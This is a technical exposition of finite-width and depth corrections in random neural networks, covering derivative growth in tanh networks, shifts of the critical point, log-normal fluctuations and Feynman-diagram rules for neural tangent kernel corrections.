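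The factor that grows with depth, 1 + (8/3)L/n, comes from variation in the overall size of the gradient between networks, not from differences between the weights of one network. At a given input, the signal in the second layer depends on only one combination of each neuron's n incoming weights. The other n − 1 combinations remain independent Gaussians, and they determine nearly all of the gradient that reaches the first layer. The first-layer neurons therefore receive gradients that are close to independent Gaussians with a common variance, however deep the network is. In a single wide network V/M² is then close to C, and the factor that grows with depth is E[M²]/E[M]². A single learning rate suits the first-layer weights about as well in a deep network as in a shallow one, but the right rate is harder to predict before the weights of a deep network are drawn.

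### Second and higher derivatives

Some training methods use higher derivatives of the output with respect to the input. A physics-informed network, for example, learns to satisfy a differential equation, so its loss may contain second or third derivatives. Singh and Singh calculated how these derivatives grow with depth when the input x is a single number.

Let v_k be the infinite-width variance of the k-th derivative of a preactivation z(x). By the chain rule, the first derivative of σ(z) is σ′z′ and the second is σ″z′² + σ′z″, where the primes on z denote derivatives with respect to x. If the variance of z is the same at every x, then z and z′ are uncorrelated and therefore independent. Averaging the square of σ′z′ and multiplying by C_W gives v₁^(ℓ+1) = χ₁v₁^(ℓ). For the second derivative, the average of z′⁴ is 3v₁², and the recursion is

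v₂^(ℓ+1) = χ₁v₂^(ℓ) + 3χ₂(v₁^(ℓ))².

For an odd σ, the cross term σ′σ″z′²z″ contributes even though the average of σ′σ″ is zero, because z″ is correlated with z, with E[zz″] = −v₁. In v₂, an equal and opposite correction to the average of (σ′z″)² happens to cancel this contribution. In v₃ the cancellation is incomplete. For the tanh network, ignoring the correlation would drop terms from v₃, one of which is 29 per cent as large as the total growth per layer.

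At χ₁ = 1, v₁ stays constant and each layer adds 3χ₂v₁² to v₂. The third derivative receives contributions from v₂ and from the covariance of z′ and z‴, both of which change linearly with depth, so it grows quadratically:

v₂ ≈ 3χ₂v₁²L, v₃ ≈ (45/2)χ₂²v₁³L².

In the tanh example, v₁ settles at about 0.32, so v₂ grows by 0.17 per layer and v₃ grows as 0.23L². According to these leading terms, after 100 layers a typical slope is 0.56, a typical second derivative is about 4, and a typical third derivative is about 48. Changing χ₁ doesn't help, because v₁ itself then grows or decays exponentially.

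The compression law leads to the same formulas. Two inputs a small distance δ apart start with ε₀ = v₁δ²/(2K*), and the covariance of their outputs is K*(1 − ε_L). Expanding this in δ gives

K* − v₁δ²/2 + χ₂Lv₁²δ⁴/8 − χ₂²L²v₁³δ⁶/32 + …

To leading order in L, the last two coefficients are v₂/24 and −v₃/720, which reproduce both growth laws, so compression and the growth of higher derivatives are the same effect. Nearby inputs keep their distance while inputs further apart move closer together, so the function has to bend more and more sharply in between. The next term of the expansion gives v₄ ≈ 315χ₂³v₁⁴L³.

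Singh and Singh tested the first three derivatives on 16 random tanh networks of width 65,536 and depth 256. The variance of the first derivative showed no trend with depth. The variance of the second grew by 0.172 ± 0.009 per layer, against a predicted 0.170 ± 0.007. For the variance of the third, the quadratic coefficient was 0.25 ± 0.04, against a predicted 0.229 ± 0.013. They do not claim a law for the fourth derivative. The fitted powers of depth for the second, third and fourth derivatives were 0.85, 1.80 and 2.63, which are below 1, 2 and 3, as expected when lower powers of depth still contribute.

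These growth laws hold when the width goes to infinity first, at a fixed depth. The simulated networks stay close to this limit because L/n is only 0.004. Hanin's estimates give the power of 1/n in the corrections, but his explicit recursions stop at the first derivative, so how the 1/n correction to v₂ or v₃ grows with depth is an open question. In the recursion for v₂, the term 3χ₂v₁² contains the square of the slope variance. In a finite network this variance fluctuates between networks, so the average of its square exceeds the square of its average by a relative amount of order L/n. This suggests a correction to v₂ of the same relative order, but other terms could cancel it or outgrow it.

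The simulations do not settle the question either. Singh and Singh ran the recursions forward from layer 64 and compared the results with 64 networks at each of three widths. The largest deviation was 14.8 per cent at width 16,384, 3.9 per cent at 65,536 and 2.9 per cent at 262,144. They could not estimate a reliable power of n from these values because the last two were only one to two standard errors from zero.

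### ReLU and residual networks

v₂ stops growing if χ₂ = 0, but this requires σ″ to vanish almost everywhere, as it does for ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks. It cannot satisfy a second-order differential equation point by point, although it can still approximate a solution in a formulation without pointwise second derivatives. Sine, another popular activation function for solving differential equations, has χ₂ > 0, so its second derivatives grow with depth like those of tanh.

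Singh and Singh conclude that no choice of C_W and C_b gives a network with nonzero second derivatives whose variance is stable. Their theorem assumes one-dimensional inputs and K* > 0, so it does not cover tanh at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, where K* = 0. If x has several components and varies while its length stays fixed, the correlation between two inputs in that network converges with depth to a fixed function of the angle between them. The variances of the output and all its derivatives along such a path then fall as 1/L. Rescaling the output by an overall factor would stabilise them all, but the network's deep layers are nearly linear.

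The remedy they propose is a residual network in which each layer adds only a small change:

z^(ℓ+1) = z^(ℓ) + L^(−1/2) [Wσ(z^(ℓ)) + b].

Since W has mean zero and is independent of the earlier layers, the variances of the two terms add. Each layer then raises v_k by at most (B v_k + M)/L, where B and M do not depend on the depth, so v_k stays bounded over L layers. They prove this for derivatives of every fixed order, assuming jointly Gaussian derivatives and a σ with bounded derivatives.

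In their simulations at width 16,384, increasing the depth from 8 to 512 layers multiplied the variances of the second, third and fourth derivatives by 23, 590 and 18,000 in the plain network, and by 1.39, 1.70 and 2.22 in the residual network. These networks were untrained. Singh and Singh cite some related practical evidence from Wang and colleagues, who found that physics-informed networks become less accurate as layers are added, and improved them with residual branches that start at zero and grow during training.

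### Bounds that hold at finite width

A variance describes the derivative at one input, averaged over networks. Guaranteeing that a particular network is nowhere too steep requires a bound that holds at every input. The simplest such bound is the product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors. For a square Gaussian matrix with C_W = 1, this factor is close to 2, so the bound grows roughly as 2^L.

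Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026) avoid this exponential growth in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*. The highest-order derivative enters each layer as a vector that depends only on earlier weights. The layer's Gaussian matrix is independent of that vector, so it stretches the vector by a factor close to 1, even though it stretches a few directions by a factor of 2. By checking a finite but sufficiently dense set of vectors, they show that in a wide enough network with L layers, the factor is at most 1 + 1/L for all relevant vectors, apart from a small additive error. The product of these factors over all L layers is less than e.

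With probability at least 1 − η, every mixed derivative with respect to k different input coordinates is then at most

C₀ k! (C₁L)^(k−1) × 3^k

in size, for all inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. C₀ and C₁ are constants whose values they do not calculate. The bound on the first derivatives does not depend on depth, so neither does the bound on the greatest steepness of the network. Unlike the growth laws for v₂ and v₃, the theorem applies to networks of a definite finite width.

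However, the required width is at least a constant times L³n₀²(1 + log n₀). For ten layers and ten inputs, this is about 330,000 times the constant. The bounds are also far from typical values. Dick and colleagues follow Xavier initialisation, which gives the first-layer weights a variance of 2/(n₀ + n) instead of C_W/n₀. In a network this wide, the input then contributes very little to each first-layer preactivation, and a typical first derivative is of order 1/√n, while the bound is a constant. The powers of L in the bounds can also exceed the true growth. In the infinite-width calculation, the typical size of the k-th derivative (the square root of its variance) grows only as L^((k−1)/2) on the line χ₁ = 1.

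### Smooth or rough before training

The compression law gives a fairly complete picture of a deep, very wide tanh network on the line χ₁ = 1. Two inputs a distance δ apart have

ε_L = aδ²/(1 + κaLδ²), with a = v₁/(2K*).

This rises with δ and levels off near 1/(κL) once δ exceeds about 1/√(κaL). The output is therefore nearly constant, with ripples whose height and width both shrink as 1/√L. The slope of the ripples is their height divided by their width, so it does not depend on depth. Each further derivative gains a factor of √L because it involves another division by the width.

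In the tanh example with 100 layers, the output has a standard deviation of 0.75 across networks, but its values at two well-separated inputs of one network typically differ by only 0.26. The ripples are about 0.5 wide. Rice's formula for Gaussian processes gives the average number of maxima and minima per unit of x as √(v₂/v₁)/π, which is about 2.3 after 100 layers and 7.4 after 1,000. Such a network is flat on a large scale, but its small-scale roughness increases with depth. The large-scale flatness fits a finding by Wong and colleagues, cited by Singh and Singh, that physics-informed networks start out biased towards flat functions, which can nearly satisfy a differential equation while being far from its solution.

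In a critical ReLU network, the output's roughness comes from its kinks. When the input moves around a circle through a small angle θ, the mean squared change in slope is 4KLθ/π, which follows from expanding the ReLU kernel to third order in θ. The variance of the slope itself is K, so the slope is as large in a deep network as in a shallow one, but it changes direction over an angle of order 1/L. For tanh at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, by contrast, the first few layers fix the function's shape along the circle, and the later ones mainly shrink it.

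## Average networks, typical networks and the failure of the series

Finite-width expansions give averages over random networks, which may differ from the values in the single network being trained. The difference is small if the network is wide and shallow, but in deep networks a few rare networks can dominate the average, so that even a correctly calculated average is far from the value in almost every network.

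### Why the mean and the typical value separate

In Caesar's example, each layer multiplies a quantity that starts at 1 by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean stays at 1. But most networks have about as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, and each such pair multiplies the quantity by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 1,000 layers the typical value is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Only about 5 per cent of the networks end above 1, and fewer than one network in a thousand contributes half of the mean. A simulation of a hundred networks would probably miss all of these rare networks and give a mean that is far too small.

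Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a layer multiplies a quantity by 1 + ε, where ε is small and has mean zero, the average of ln(1 + ε) is about −½Var(ε). So the typical value, which is the exponential of the average logarithm, shrinks with each layer, although the mean does not.

The same thing happens to S, the variance of the output with the hidden layers held fixed. In a critical ReLU network, each layer multiplies S by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. E[S] stays at K, while the typical S is multiplied by about e^(−5/(2n)) at each layer. With n = L = 100, the typical S ends at 8 per cent of K.

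First-order theory can predict this if we apply it to the logarithm. When finite width does not shift the mean of S, as here,

E[ln S] = ln K − κ₄/(2K²) + …,

and inserting κ₄ = 5K²L/n gives the same decay. To keep the typical S constant, one would use C_W = 2e^(5/(2n)) for ReLU, or about 1 + 1/n for a linear network. Caesar notes that several papers have derived such corrections, but that they have not entered practice.

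### The dispute over the critical point

In the infinite-width theory, the edge of chaos is at χ₁ = 1, where a small distance between two inputs neither grows nor shrinks. Researchers have disagreed about whether finite width moves this edge.

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, used Feynman diagrams to look for a shift in the critical point at finite width. They treated depth as continuous time and calculated how the signal at one depth correlates with the signal at another. The correlation length, which measures how far this correlation extends, is infinite at the critical point. If finite width moved it, the corrected correlation length should become infinite at a different C_W.

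Grosvenor and Jefferson expanded in T/n, where T is the depth in units of time, and summed two infinite families of diagrams. In the "cactus" diagrams, each pair of vertices contributes 1/n and a loop over neurons contributes n, so the powers of n cancel. The "mushroom" diagrams have one pair of vertices without such a loop, which leaves a factor of 1/n, and an unrestricted time integral supplies the factor T. They did this for a linear activation function and for tanh cut off after its cubic term. In both cases, the summed diagrams changed the correlation length but not the critical point.

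They warned that this conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism", because their series converges only below the critical C_W and the theory breaks down at the critical point itself. A simple formula shows how a series can hide a shift. The function 1/(a − δ) is infinite at a = δ, but its expansion in δ is

1/a + δ/a² + δ²/a³ + …,

and every term of this is infinite at a = 0. The first-order term that Grosvenor and Jefferson found for the linear network has the same structure. For signals that vary slowly with depth, it contains one more power of 1/(1 − C_W) than the term before it, in units where the infinite-width critical value is 1. Whether the critical point moves therefore depends on the sum of all orders.

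Simulations did find a shift. Caesar cites several, including one by Tamai and colleagues, in which the transition occurs at a larger C_W than the infinite-width theory predicts, and the difference shrinks as width increases. Grosvenor and Jefferson cite an experiment that suggests a shift in the opposite direction. At a width of 784 and C_b = 0.05, the critical C_W appeared to be about 1.55, below the predicted 1.76.

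### The distance between inputs as a random walk

Caesar's resolution, published in November 2026, starts from two inputs that are very close together. Let D^(ℓ) be the variance of the difference between their preactivations in layer ℓ, with the earlier layers held fixed. Then

D^(ℓ+1)/D^(ℓ) = (C_W/n) Σ_j σ′(z_j)² η_j²,

where η_j is the difference at neuron j, rescaled to a standard Gaussian. Each layer multiplies D by a random factor, so ln D performs a random walk. The average step, called the drift, is

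ln χ₁ + a₁/n.

At infinite width, the drift is zero on the line χ₁ = 1. At finite width a₁ is negative, mainly for the same reason as in the example with 1.1 and 0.9. The sum over neurons has a relative variance of

(3⟨σ′⁴⟩/⟨σ′²⟩² − 1)/n,

and half of this comes off the average logarithm. For tanh at C_b = 0.05 and C_W = 1.761, this effect contributes −1.51 to a₁. The full value is −1.68, because the signal size also fluctuates and the difference between the inputs becomes slightly aligned with the signal.

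To keep the typical distance constant, ln χ₁ must therefore be 1.68/n instead of zero. Increasing C_W at fixed C_b raises ln χ₁ by only about 0.21 per unit of C_W, because it also enlarges the signals and pushes them onto the flatter parts of tanh. The critical C_W thus rises by 1.68/(0.21n), or about 8/n.

The mean distance behaves differently. After many layers ln D is roughly Gaussian, with a variance that grows by b₁/n per layer, where b₁ = 3.99 at this setting. The mean of D exceeds its typical value by a factor of exp(½Var(ln D)), so its logarithm changes by about

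(a₁ + b₁/2)/n = 0.32/n

per layer. The mean distance grows at a setting where the typical distance shrinks, and keeping it constant requires a smaller C_W, by roughly 1.5/n. This growth does not come from the averaging over neurons, whose contributions to a₁ and b₁/2 cancel. It comes mainly from the signal size, whose fluctuations last for several layers and so push successive factors in the same direction. Caesar regards 0.32 as a rough estimate, because rare networks carry the mean. The rates he measured along the critical line, multiplied by n, were between 0.1 and 0.8.

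All of this concerns very small distances. Larger distances are also compressed, more strongly the larger they are, so fluctuations lower the mean. For inputs a finite distance apart, even the mean distance can therefore shrink faster than at infinite width, as Tamai and colleagues observed.

In Caesar's view, the calculations and the simulations do not contradict each other. At fixed depth L, a shift of order 1/n in the critical point, where n is the width, multiplies an average by e^(cL/n) = 1 + cL/n + …. In an expansion in L/n, this appears as an ordinary correction, and it looks like a displaced critical point only when the depth is comparable to the width. The expansions also average over networks, while most of the simulations follow single networks and therefore show the typical distance.

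This is a convincing account of how such a disagreement can arise, but Caesar's random walk does not directly reproduce Grosvenor and Jefferson's result, because it describes the distance between two inputs, while they calculated the correlation of one input's signal between layers. The walk also does not explain the experiment at width 784, where the predicted shift is 0.01 upwards and the reported shift is 0.21 downwards.

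### Checks of the predicted shift

For Gaussian weights, one can follow two inputs through a network of any width without sampling a weight matrix. Given a layer's two variances and covariance, its n pairs of preactivations are independent draws from a two-variable Gaussian. Averages over these pairs then give the variances and covariance for the next layer. Caesar used this exact procedure to find the C_W at which the drift changes sign.

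For widths of 256 and above, the measured shift agreed with the first-order formula within the statistical error. At n = 64, the measured shift was 0.14 and the predicted shift was 0.12. The relative gap between the two decreased in proportion to 1/n, as expected if it comes from the next order of the expansion.

The formula breaks down at C_b = 0, where the infinite-width critical point of tanh is C_W = 1. Just above this point, ln χ₁ grows only as (C_W − 1)²/3, so cancelling a drift of about −1/n requires a shift in C_W of order 1/√n, which a series in whole powers of 1/n cannot produce. Solving for zero drift without linearising gives a critical C_W of 1.31 at n = 64 and 1.13 at n = 256.

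Orthogonal weight matrices test the mechanism because they preserve lengths, so only the activation function makes D fluctuate. The theory then predicts a₁ = −0.51 instead of −1.68. The measured shift was about a quarter of that with Gaussian weights, but the measured drift and shift were both 13 to 18 per cent below the prediction, and Caesar has not found the cause. Independent non-Gaussian weights, such as the uniform ones PyTorch uses by default, would add another term of order 1/n, which he has not evaluated for tanh.

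He also sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with n = 64 and L = 200, at the infinite-width critical point. The average change in ln D was −5.29 ± 0.07, close to the predicted −5.24, and the distance shrank for 93 per cent of the pairs. About 40 per cent of the variance in ln D was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest differed from pair to pair. The typical value is therefore a good guide to most pairs, but the distance can still change by very different amounts for two pairs in the same network.

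Gradients follow the same random walk. Backpropagation multiplies them by the transposes of the matrices used in the forward pass, and a matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution. At the infinite-width critical point with n = 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.076 times its value at the output, while the mean was 1.6 times the output value. Judging by the mean alone, the gradient would seem to survive, although in most networks it has nearly vanished. With the shifted C_W, the median was 0.83 times the output value.

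### Does the correction help training?

Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs, without normalisation layers or residual connections. He chose the signal size K* to keep compression over the full depth moderate. He compared the infinite-width critical point with a version that includes the 1/n correction. Both had the same K* at 32 layers.

At that depth, a comparison of 1,000 pairs of networks found that the correction had no detectable effect on test accuracy (a difference of 0.00006 ± 0.00016). The corrected networks trained slightly faster, reaching 85 per cent training accuracy after an average of 158.5 steps, against 165.7 for the uncorrected networks. A small effect is plausible because the correction changes C_W by only 0.03, and even without it the typical squared distance between nearby inputs falls by about half over the 32 layers.

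With 96 layers, the accuracies were 0.903 ± 0.006 with the correction and 0.893 ± 0.010 without it, again not clearly different. The standard choice C_W = 1, C_b = 0 reached 0.713. Most of the improvement over that choice therefore came from the signal size and the scaling of the first layer.

Raising C_W by the first-order shift at fixed C_b did not help either. In a separate comparison at 96 layers, accuracy was 0.879 with the shift and 0.892 without it, but the two runs used different learning rates, and at equal rates the gap was less than two standard errors. The larger C_W also increases K*, so the network compresses the differences between inputs more strongly.

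### When depth grows with width

At fixed depth L, all corrections vanish as the width n goes to infinity. To keep them, one can let n and L go to infinity together, with L/n approaching a fixed number ξ. Hanin points out that terms of order 1/nᵏ often grow like Lᵏ, so in this joint limit they contribute at every order.

For a critical ReLU network, E[S²]/K² is (1 + 5/n)^L. In the joint limit, the term of order k in its expansion becomes (5ξ)ᵏ/k!. At ξ = 1, the first six corrections are 5, 12.5, 20.8, 26.0, 26.0 and 21.7. They start to fall only after the fifth, and it takes eleven of them to come within 1 per cent of the total, e⁵ ≈ 148. We can add up, or "resum", this series because we know every term, but for most networks we know only the first few.

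Treating ln S as a random walk avoids the series. In the ReLU network, ln S is a sum of L independent steps, each with a mean of about −5/(2n) and a variance of about 5/n. By the central limit theorem, ln(S/K) approaches a Gaussian with mean −5ξ/2 and variance 5ξ, so S is approximately log-normal. For a linear network, the mean is −ξ and the variance is 2ξ.

A deep linear network is a product of random matrices, and for a single input a ReLU network is a similar product in which random rows are set to zero. Nica and Ortmann credit the log-normal limit to a 2020 paper by Hanin and Nica on such products. The table applies this limit to ReLU networks, for which the mean of S/K is always 1. The last column gives the share of networks, counted down from the largest S, that accounts for half of this mean.

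| L/n | Typical S/K | Networks above the mean | Networks that supply half of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 46% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 21% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 13% | 1.3% |

The mean is close to the typical value when L/n = 0.01, but it describes very few networks when L/n = 1.

Nica and Ortmann conclude that a finite number of cumulants cannot describe a network when L/n is of order one. Even the full set of cumulants would not determine the limiting distribution, because other distributions have exactly the same moments as a log-normal variable.

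Less is known when there is more than one input. Nica and Ortmann cite work by Jakub and Nica in which the angle between two inputs of a ReLU network changes randomly from layer to layer, and L/n governs this change. For tanh, the factors in successive layers are not independent, and Caesar's random walk is an approximation for nearby inputs.

### Para-Gaussian distributions

For smaller L/n, a Gaussian with a correction can be accurate enough. Nica and Ortmann use the name "para-Gaussian" for a Gaussian density multiplied by one plus a polynomial whose coefficients come from the fourth cumulants. For a single neuron, this is the start of the Edgeworth expansion. They introduced the distribution in a workshop paper, for one neuron in a network with one hidden layer. In October 2026 they extended it to networks of any depth and to the joint distribution of several neurons and inputs.

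The joint distribution shows how strongly two neurons in the same layer depend on each other through their shared S. Let x and y be the preactivations of two neurons for the same input, with variance 1. Dividing their joint density by the product of their separate densities gives approximately

1 + (κ₄/4)(x² − 1)(y² − 1).

For independent neurons this ratio would be 1. After four hidden layers of a ReLU network with n = 64, κ₄ is 0.35. The ratio is then 1.09 when both neurons are at zero, 1.79 when both are at 2, and 0.74 when one is at zero and the other at 2.

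Nica and Ortmann find the coefficients in a deep network by working forward through the layers. A para-Gaussian average is a Gaussian average with an extra polynomial factor, so they can use the approximate distribution of one layer to calculate the average covariance and fourth cumulants of the next. They centre the distribution on the finite network's average covariance, which removes the need for a separate term for the finite-width correction to the kernel. Celli's expansion, which they compare with their own, needs this term because it is centred on the infinite-width kernel. It extends to any order in 1/n at fixed depth.

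The approximation is weakest in the tails. For linear networks of width 32 with four hidden layers and two inputs, simulations matched the para-Gaussian density closely in the central region. Further out, the para-Gaussian density kept growing relative to the Gaussian, but the simulated density did not. In ReLU networks, the para-Gaussian density also becomes negative near z² = 3K once L/n exceeds about 0.17, even with the exact value of κ₄.

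## Finite-width corrections to the neural tangent kernel

At infinite width, the neural tangent kernel Θ (the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at two inputs) is a fixed number for each pair of inputs. At finite width, it varies from one random network to the next and is correlated with the output, and its ensemble average can differ from the infinite-width value. Guillen and colleagues calculate these effects with Feynman diagrams.

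### Why the rules for preactivations are not enough

The NTK, like the kernel, obeys a recursion from layer to layer. Without biases, layer ℓ + 1 computes z_i = n^(−1/2) Σ_j W_ij σ(z_j). Guillen and colleagues train weights W_ij of variance C_W, so their NTK is the one used so far divided by C_W. For a single input, differentiating z_i and z_j gives

Θ_ij^(ℓ+1) = (δ_ij/n) Σ_k σ(z_k)² + (1/n) Σ_kl W_ik W_jl σ′(z_k) σ′(z_l) Θ_kl^(ℓ),

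where Θ_ij is the inner product of the gradients of neurons i and j. The first sum comes from the weights W themselves. The second comes from all earlier weights, which influence z_i and z_j only through W. At infinite width the sums settle at their averages, Θ_ij vanishes for i ≠ j, and the diagonal entries follow

Θ^(ℓ+1) = ⟨σ²⟩ + C_W ⟨σ′²⟩ Θ^(ℓ).

At finite width the sums fluctuate, as S does. The diagrams of Banta and colleagues do not cover these fluctuations, because they rely on preactivations being linear in W, and so exactly Gaussian once the earlier layers are fixed. The NTK is quadratic in W, so it is not Gaussian even with those layers fixed, and it depends on the same weights as the preactivations.

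In a linear network with one hidden layer of width n, C_W = 1, input x = 1 and two outputs f₁ and f₂, the off-diagonal component of the neural tangent kernel is Θ₁₂ = (1/n) Σ_k v₁ₖv₂ₖ, where v₁ₖ and v₂ₖ are the output weights. Θ₁₂ stays random even when we fix the hidden preactivations uₖ, and it is correlated with the product f₁f₂ because both depend on the same output weights.

### Five tensors

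To first order in 1/n, five tensors describe the joint fluctuations of the outputs and the NTK. Each is a table of numbers with one entry for every choice of four inputs. In the notation of Roberts and Yaida, which Guillen and colleagues adopt, they are V, D, F, A and B. With a single input, each reduces to one number, and the linear example gives all five exactly:

| Tensor | Meaning for two outputs | Linear example |
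|---|---|---|
| V/n | covariance of f₁² and f₂² | 2/n |
| D/n | covariance of f₁² and Θ₂₂ | 2/n |
| F/n | average of f₁ f₂ Θ₁₂ | 1/n |
| A/n | covariance of Θ₁₁ and Θ₂₂ | 2/n |
| B/n | variance of Θ₁₂ | 1/n |

V/n is the fourth cumulant κ₄. V, D and A measure how two different neurons vary together because they receive signals from the same layer. F and B arise because the NTK connects two neurons through their own weights.

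For a single output, all the neuron labels coincide and the contributions add. The variance of Θ is (A + 2B)/n, which gives the 4/n already found for this network. The covariance of f² and Θ is (D + 2F)/n, also 4/n. In this example, networks with larger outputs tend to have a larger NTK, so they learn faster at first.

The shifts in the averages of the kernel and the NTK complete the first-order description. Describing training requires six further tensors built from higher derivatives of the output. These tensors can be computed with the same diagrams.

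### The rules

Roberts and Yaida derived the recursions for these tensors algebraically. Guillen and colleagues say their diagrams can replace several pages of this algebra with a few lines. Their rules, given below for a single input, express a tensor in layer ℓ + 1 in terms of quantities in layer ℓ.

1. Draw a solid external line for each preactivation and two dotted lines of the same colour for each NTK, one for each of its two gradients.
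2. Join the external lines in pairs at cubic vertices. Each vertex has one internal connection, which leads to a neuron in layer ℓ and carries a label. The possible vertices are in the table below.
3. Connect the labels that belong to the same neuron to a blob, the propagator, which stands for the Gaussian average of their product. If the two gradients of one NTK reach the same blob through different vertices, multiply by the infinite-width Θ^(ℓ).
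4. Connect blobs of different neurons only through a quartic vertex, which stands for V, D, F, A or B in layer ℓ. Solid lines from it differentiate a blob's contents, as in the rules for preactivations, but dotted lines do not.
5. Multiply all the factors, sum over the neurons, and keep the diagrams of the required order in 1/n.

| External lines at the vertex | Factor | Label |
|---|---|---|
| two solid | C_W/n | Δ(σ²) |
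| both dotted lines of one NTK | 1/n | ΔΩ |
| both dotted lines of one NTK, continuing to layer ℓ | C_W/n | σ′² |
| one solid and one dotted | C_W/n | σσ′ |
| dotted lines of two different NTKs | C_W/n | σ′² |

Δ again denotes the deviation from the Gaussian average, and Ω = σ² + C_WΘσ′² is one neuron's contribution to the next layer's NTK. An NTK's vertex has two options because the NTK can vary through either the activations of layer ℓ, which ΔΩ describes, or the NTK of layer ℓ.

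Guillen and colleagues postulate the Feynman rules for the neural tangent kernel, rather than deriving them from a probability density for the whole network as with the preactivation rules. They show that the postulated rules reproduce the known recursions at order 1/n.

### Two diagrams for F

F shows how the rules work. Its external lines are two solid ones, for z₁ and z₂, and the two dotted ones of Θ₁₂. The gradient of neuron 1 pairs with z₁ and the gradient of neuron 2 with z₂, so both vertices have the label σσ′. This leaves two possibilities:

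- Both labels belong to the same neuron of layer ℓ. There are n such neurons, one blob and one factor of Θ, with the value n (C_W/n)² ⟨σ²σ′²⟩ Θ = C_W² ⟨σ²σ′²⟩ Θ/n.
- They belong to different neurons. The two sums over neurons cancel the factors of 1/n², and F^(ℓ)/n connects the two blobs with one solid line to each. Each blob then contributes C_W⟨(σσ′)′⟩, which is the susceptibility χ_∥.

Adding them gives

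F^(ℓ+1) = C_W² ⟨σ²σ′²⟩ Θ^(ℓ) + χ_∥² F^(ℓ).

We can get the same result without diagrams. In the average of z₁z₂Θ₁₂, each weight of neuron 1 must pair with another weight of neuron 1, and likewise for neuron 2. This leaves (C_W²/n²) Σ_kl E[σ_kσ′_k σ_lσ′_l Θ_kl], where the terms with k = l and k ≠ l correspond to the two diagrams. If the widths differ, the second term is multiplied by the ratio of the width of layer ℓ to that of layer ℓ − 1.

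The first layer has F = 0, because its NTK does not depend on the weights. For the linear network at C_W = 1, the infinite-width Θ^(ℓ) equals ℓ, so F is 1 after one hidden layer and 2 + 1 = 3 after two. Counting the pairings of the network with two hidden layers gives an exact average of 3/n + 3/n², which agrees with F = 3 at first order in 1/n.

### Five diagrams for the average NTK

Write the average NTK as Θ^(ℓ) + η^(ℓ), where η is the finite-width correction. Let ω(K) = ⟨Ω⟩ and p(K) = ⟨σ′²⟩, and let primes on them denote derivatives with respect to K at fixed Θ. For a single input, the correction in the next layer is

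η^(ℓ+1) = χ_⊥ η^(ℓ) + ω′ δ^(ℓ) + ½ ω″ κ₄^(ℓ) + C_W p′ D^(ℓ)/n + 2C_W p′ F^(ℓ)/n.

Each term is one diagram:

- The NTK's own correction in layer ℓ carries over with the factor χ_⊥.
- The shift δ in the average kernel changes the Gaussian average of Ω.
- The fourth cumulant changes this average if ω is curved.
- D contributes because a neuron's slope σ′(z)² depends on the size of its signal, which is correlated with the NTK.
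- F contributes in the same way, through the weights that the neuron's signal and its gradient share.

The activation σ(z) = z² at C_W = 1/3 and K = 1 provides a check on the formula. The infinite-width NTK is 3, 7 and 37/3 in the first three layers. After one hidden layer, D = 48, F = 20 and κ₄ = 32/(3n), while η and δ are zero. With ω″ = 6 and p′ = 4, the last three terms of the formula are 32/n, 64/n and 53.3/n. The average NTK after two hidden layers is therefore 37/3 + 448/(3n), about 12 per cent above its infinite-width value at n = 100. This result happens to be exact at every width. At n = 1, for example, averaging directly over the three random weights also gives 485/3. A calculation that used only the output's statistics would miss the D and F terms, which make up almost four fifths of the correction.

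### Why ReLU has no correction at equal inputs

For ReLU and other scale-invariant activation functions, ⟨σ²⟩ is proportional to K and ⟨σ′²⟩ does not depend on K, so ω″ and p′ are zero. The kernel shift δ is also zero at equal inputs, leaving only the term χ_⊥η. Since η is zero in the first layer, it is zero in every layer.

Guillen and colleagues extend this to all orders in 1/n. Their proof states that ⟨Ω⟩ does not depend on K, although by their own formula it grows linearly. The conclusion survives, because the linear term multiplies only the correction to the kernel, which vanishes. (Their printed value of ⟨σ′²⟩ also has a minus sign in place of a plus, which would make it zero for the linear function.)

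A symmetry gives the result more directly. If we reverse the signs of all the weights entering neuron k, z_k changes sign but Θ_kk does not. Whether a ReLU neuron is on is therefore independent of Θ_kk, and at any width

E[Θ^(ℓ+1)] = ½ E[z²] + ½ C_W E[Θ^(ℓ)].

This is the infinite-width recursion, since E[z²] has no correction either. Hanin and Nica had already proved the ReLU case for a broad class of symmetric weight distributions in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019).

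The argument fails for two different inputs. A neuron contributes to the second sum only if it is on at both inputs, and the probability of this depends on the correlation between its two preactivations. That correlation varies from network to network, and because the dependence is nonlinear, the variation shifts the average probability. Linear networks have no such correction because their neurons are always on.

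### Fluctuations in deep networks

The other three tensors have recursions of the same kind as F:

B^(ℓ+1) = C_W² ⟨σ′⁴⟩ Θ² + χ_⊥² B

D^(ℓ+1) = C_W ⟨Δ(σ²) ΔΩ⟩ + χ_∥ ω′ V + χ_∥ χ_⊥ D

A^(ℓ+1) = ⟨(ΔΩ)²⟩ + ω′² V + 2 ω′ χ_⊥ D + χ_⊥² A,

with everything on the right taken from layer ℓ. Each tensor's previous value is multiplied by two susceptibilities, and both equal one at criticality. Guillen and colleagues prove the general statement, also for several inputs and higher cumulants: if the kernel is critical, so is every cumulant that involves the NTK. The choice of C_W that keeps signals stable thus also prevents exponential growth or decay of the gradient statistics, order by order in 1/n.

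What remains is a power of depth. Solving the recursions for critical networks with L hidden layers gives the following coefficients of L/n at large depth:

| Activation | κ₄/K² | D/(nKΘ) | F/(nKΘ) | A/(nΘ²) | B/(nΘ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ReLU | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7/3 | 2/3 |

The relative variance of the NTK at one input, (A + 2B)/(nΘ²), is then (4/3)L/n for the linear network and (11/3)L/n for ReLU. The ReLU average is exact, but the NTKs of individual networks vary around it, and they vary more as depth increases.

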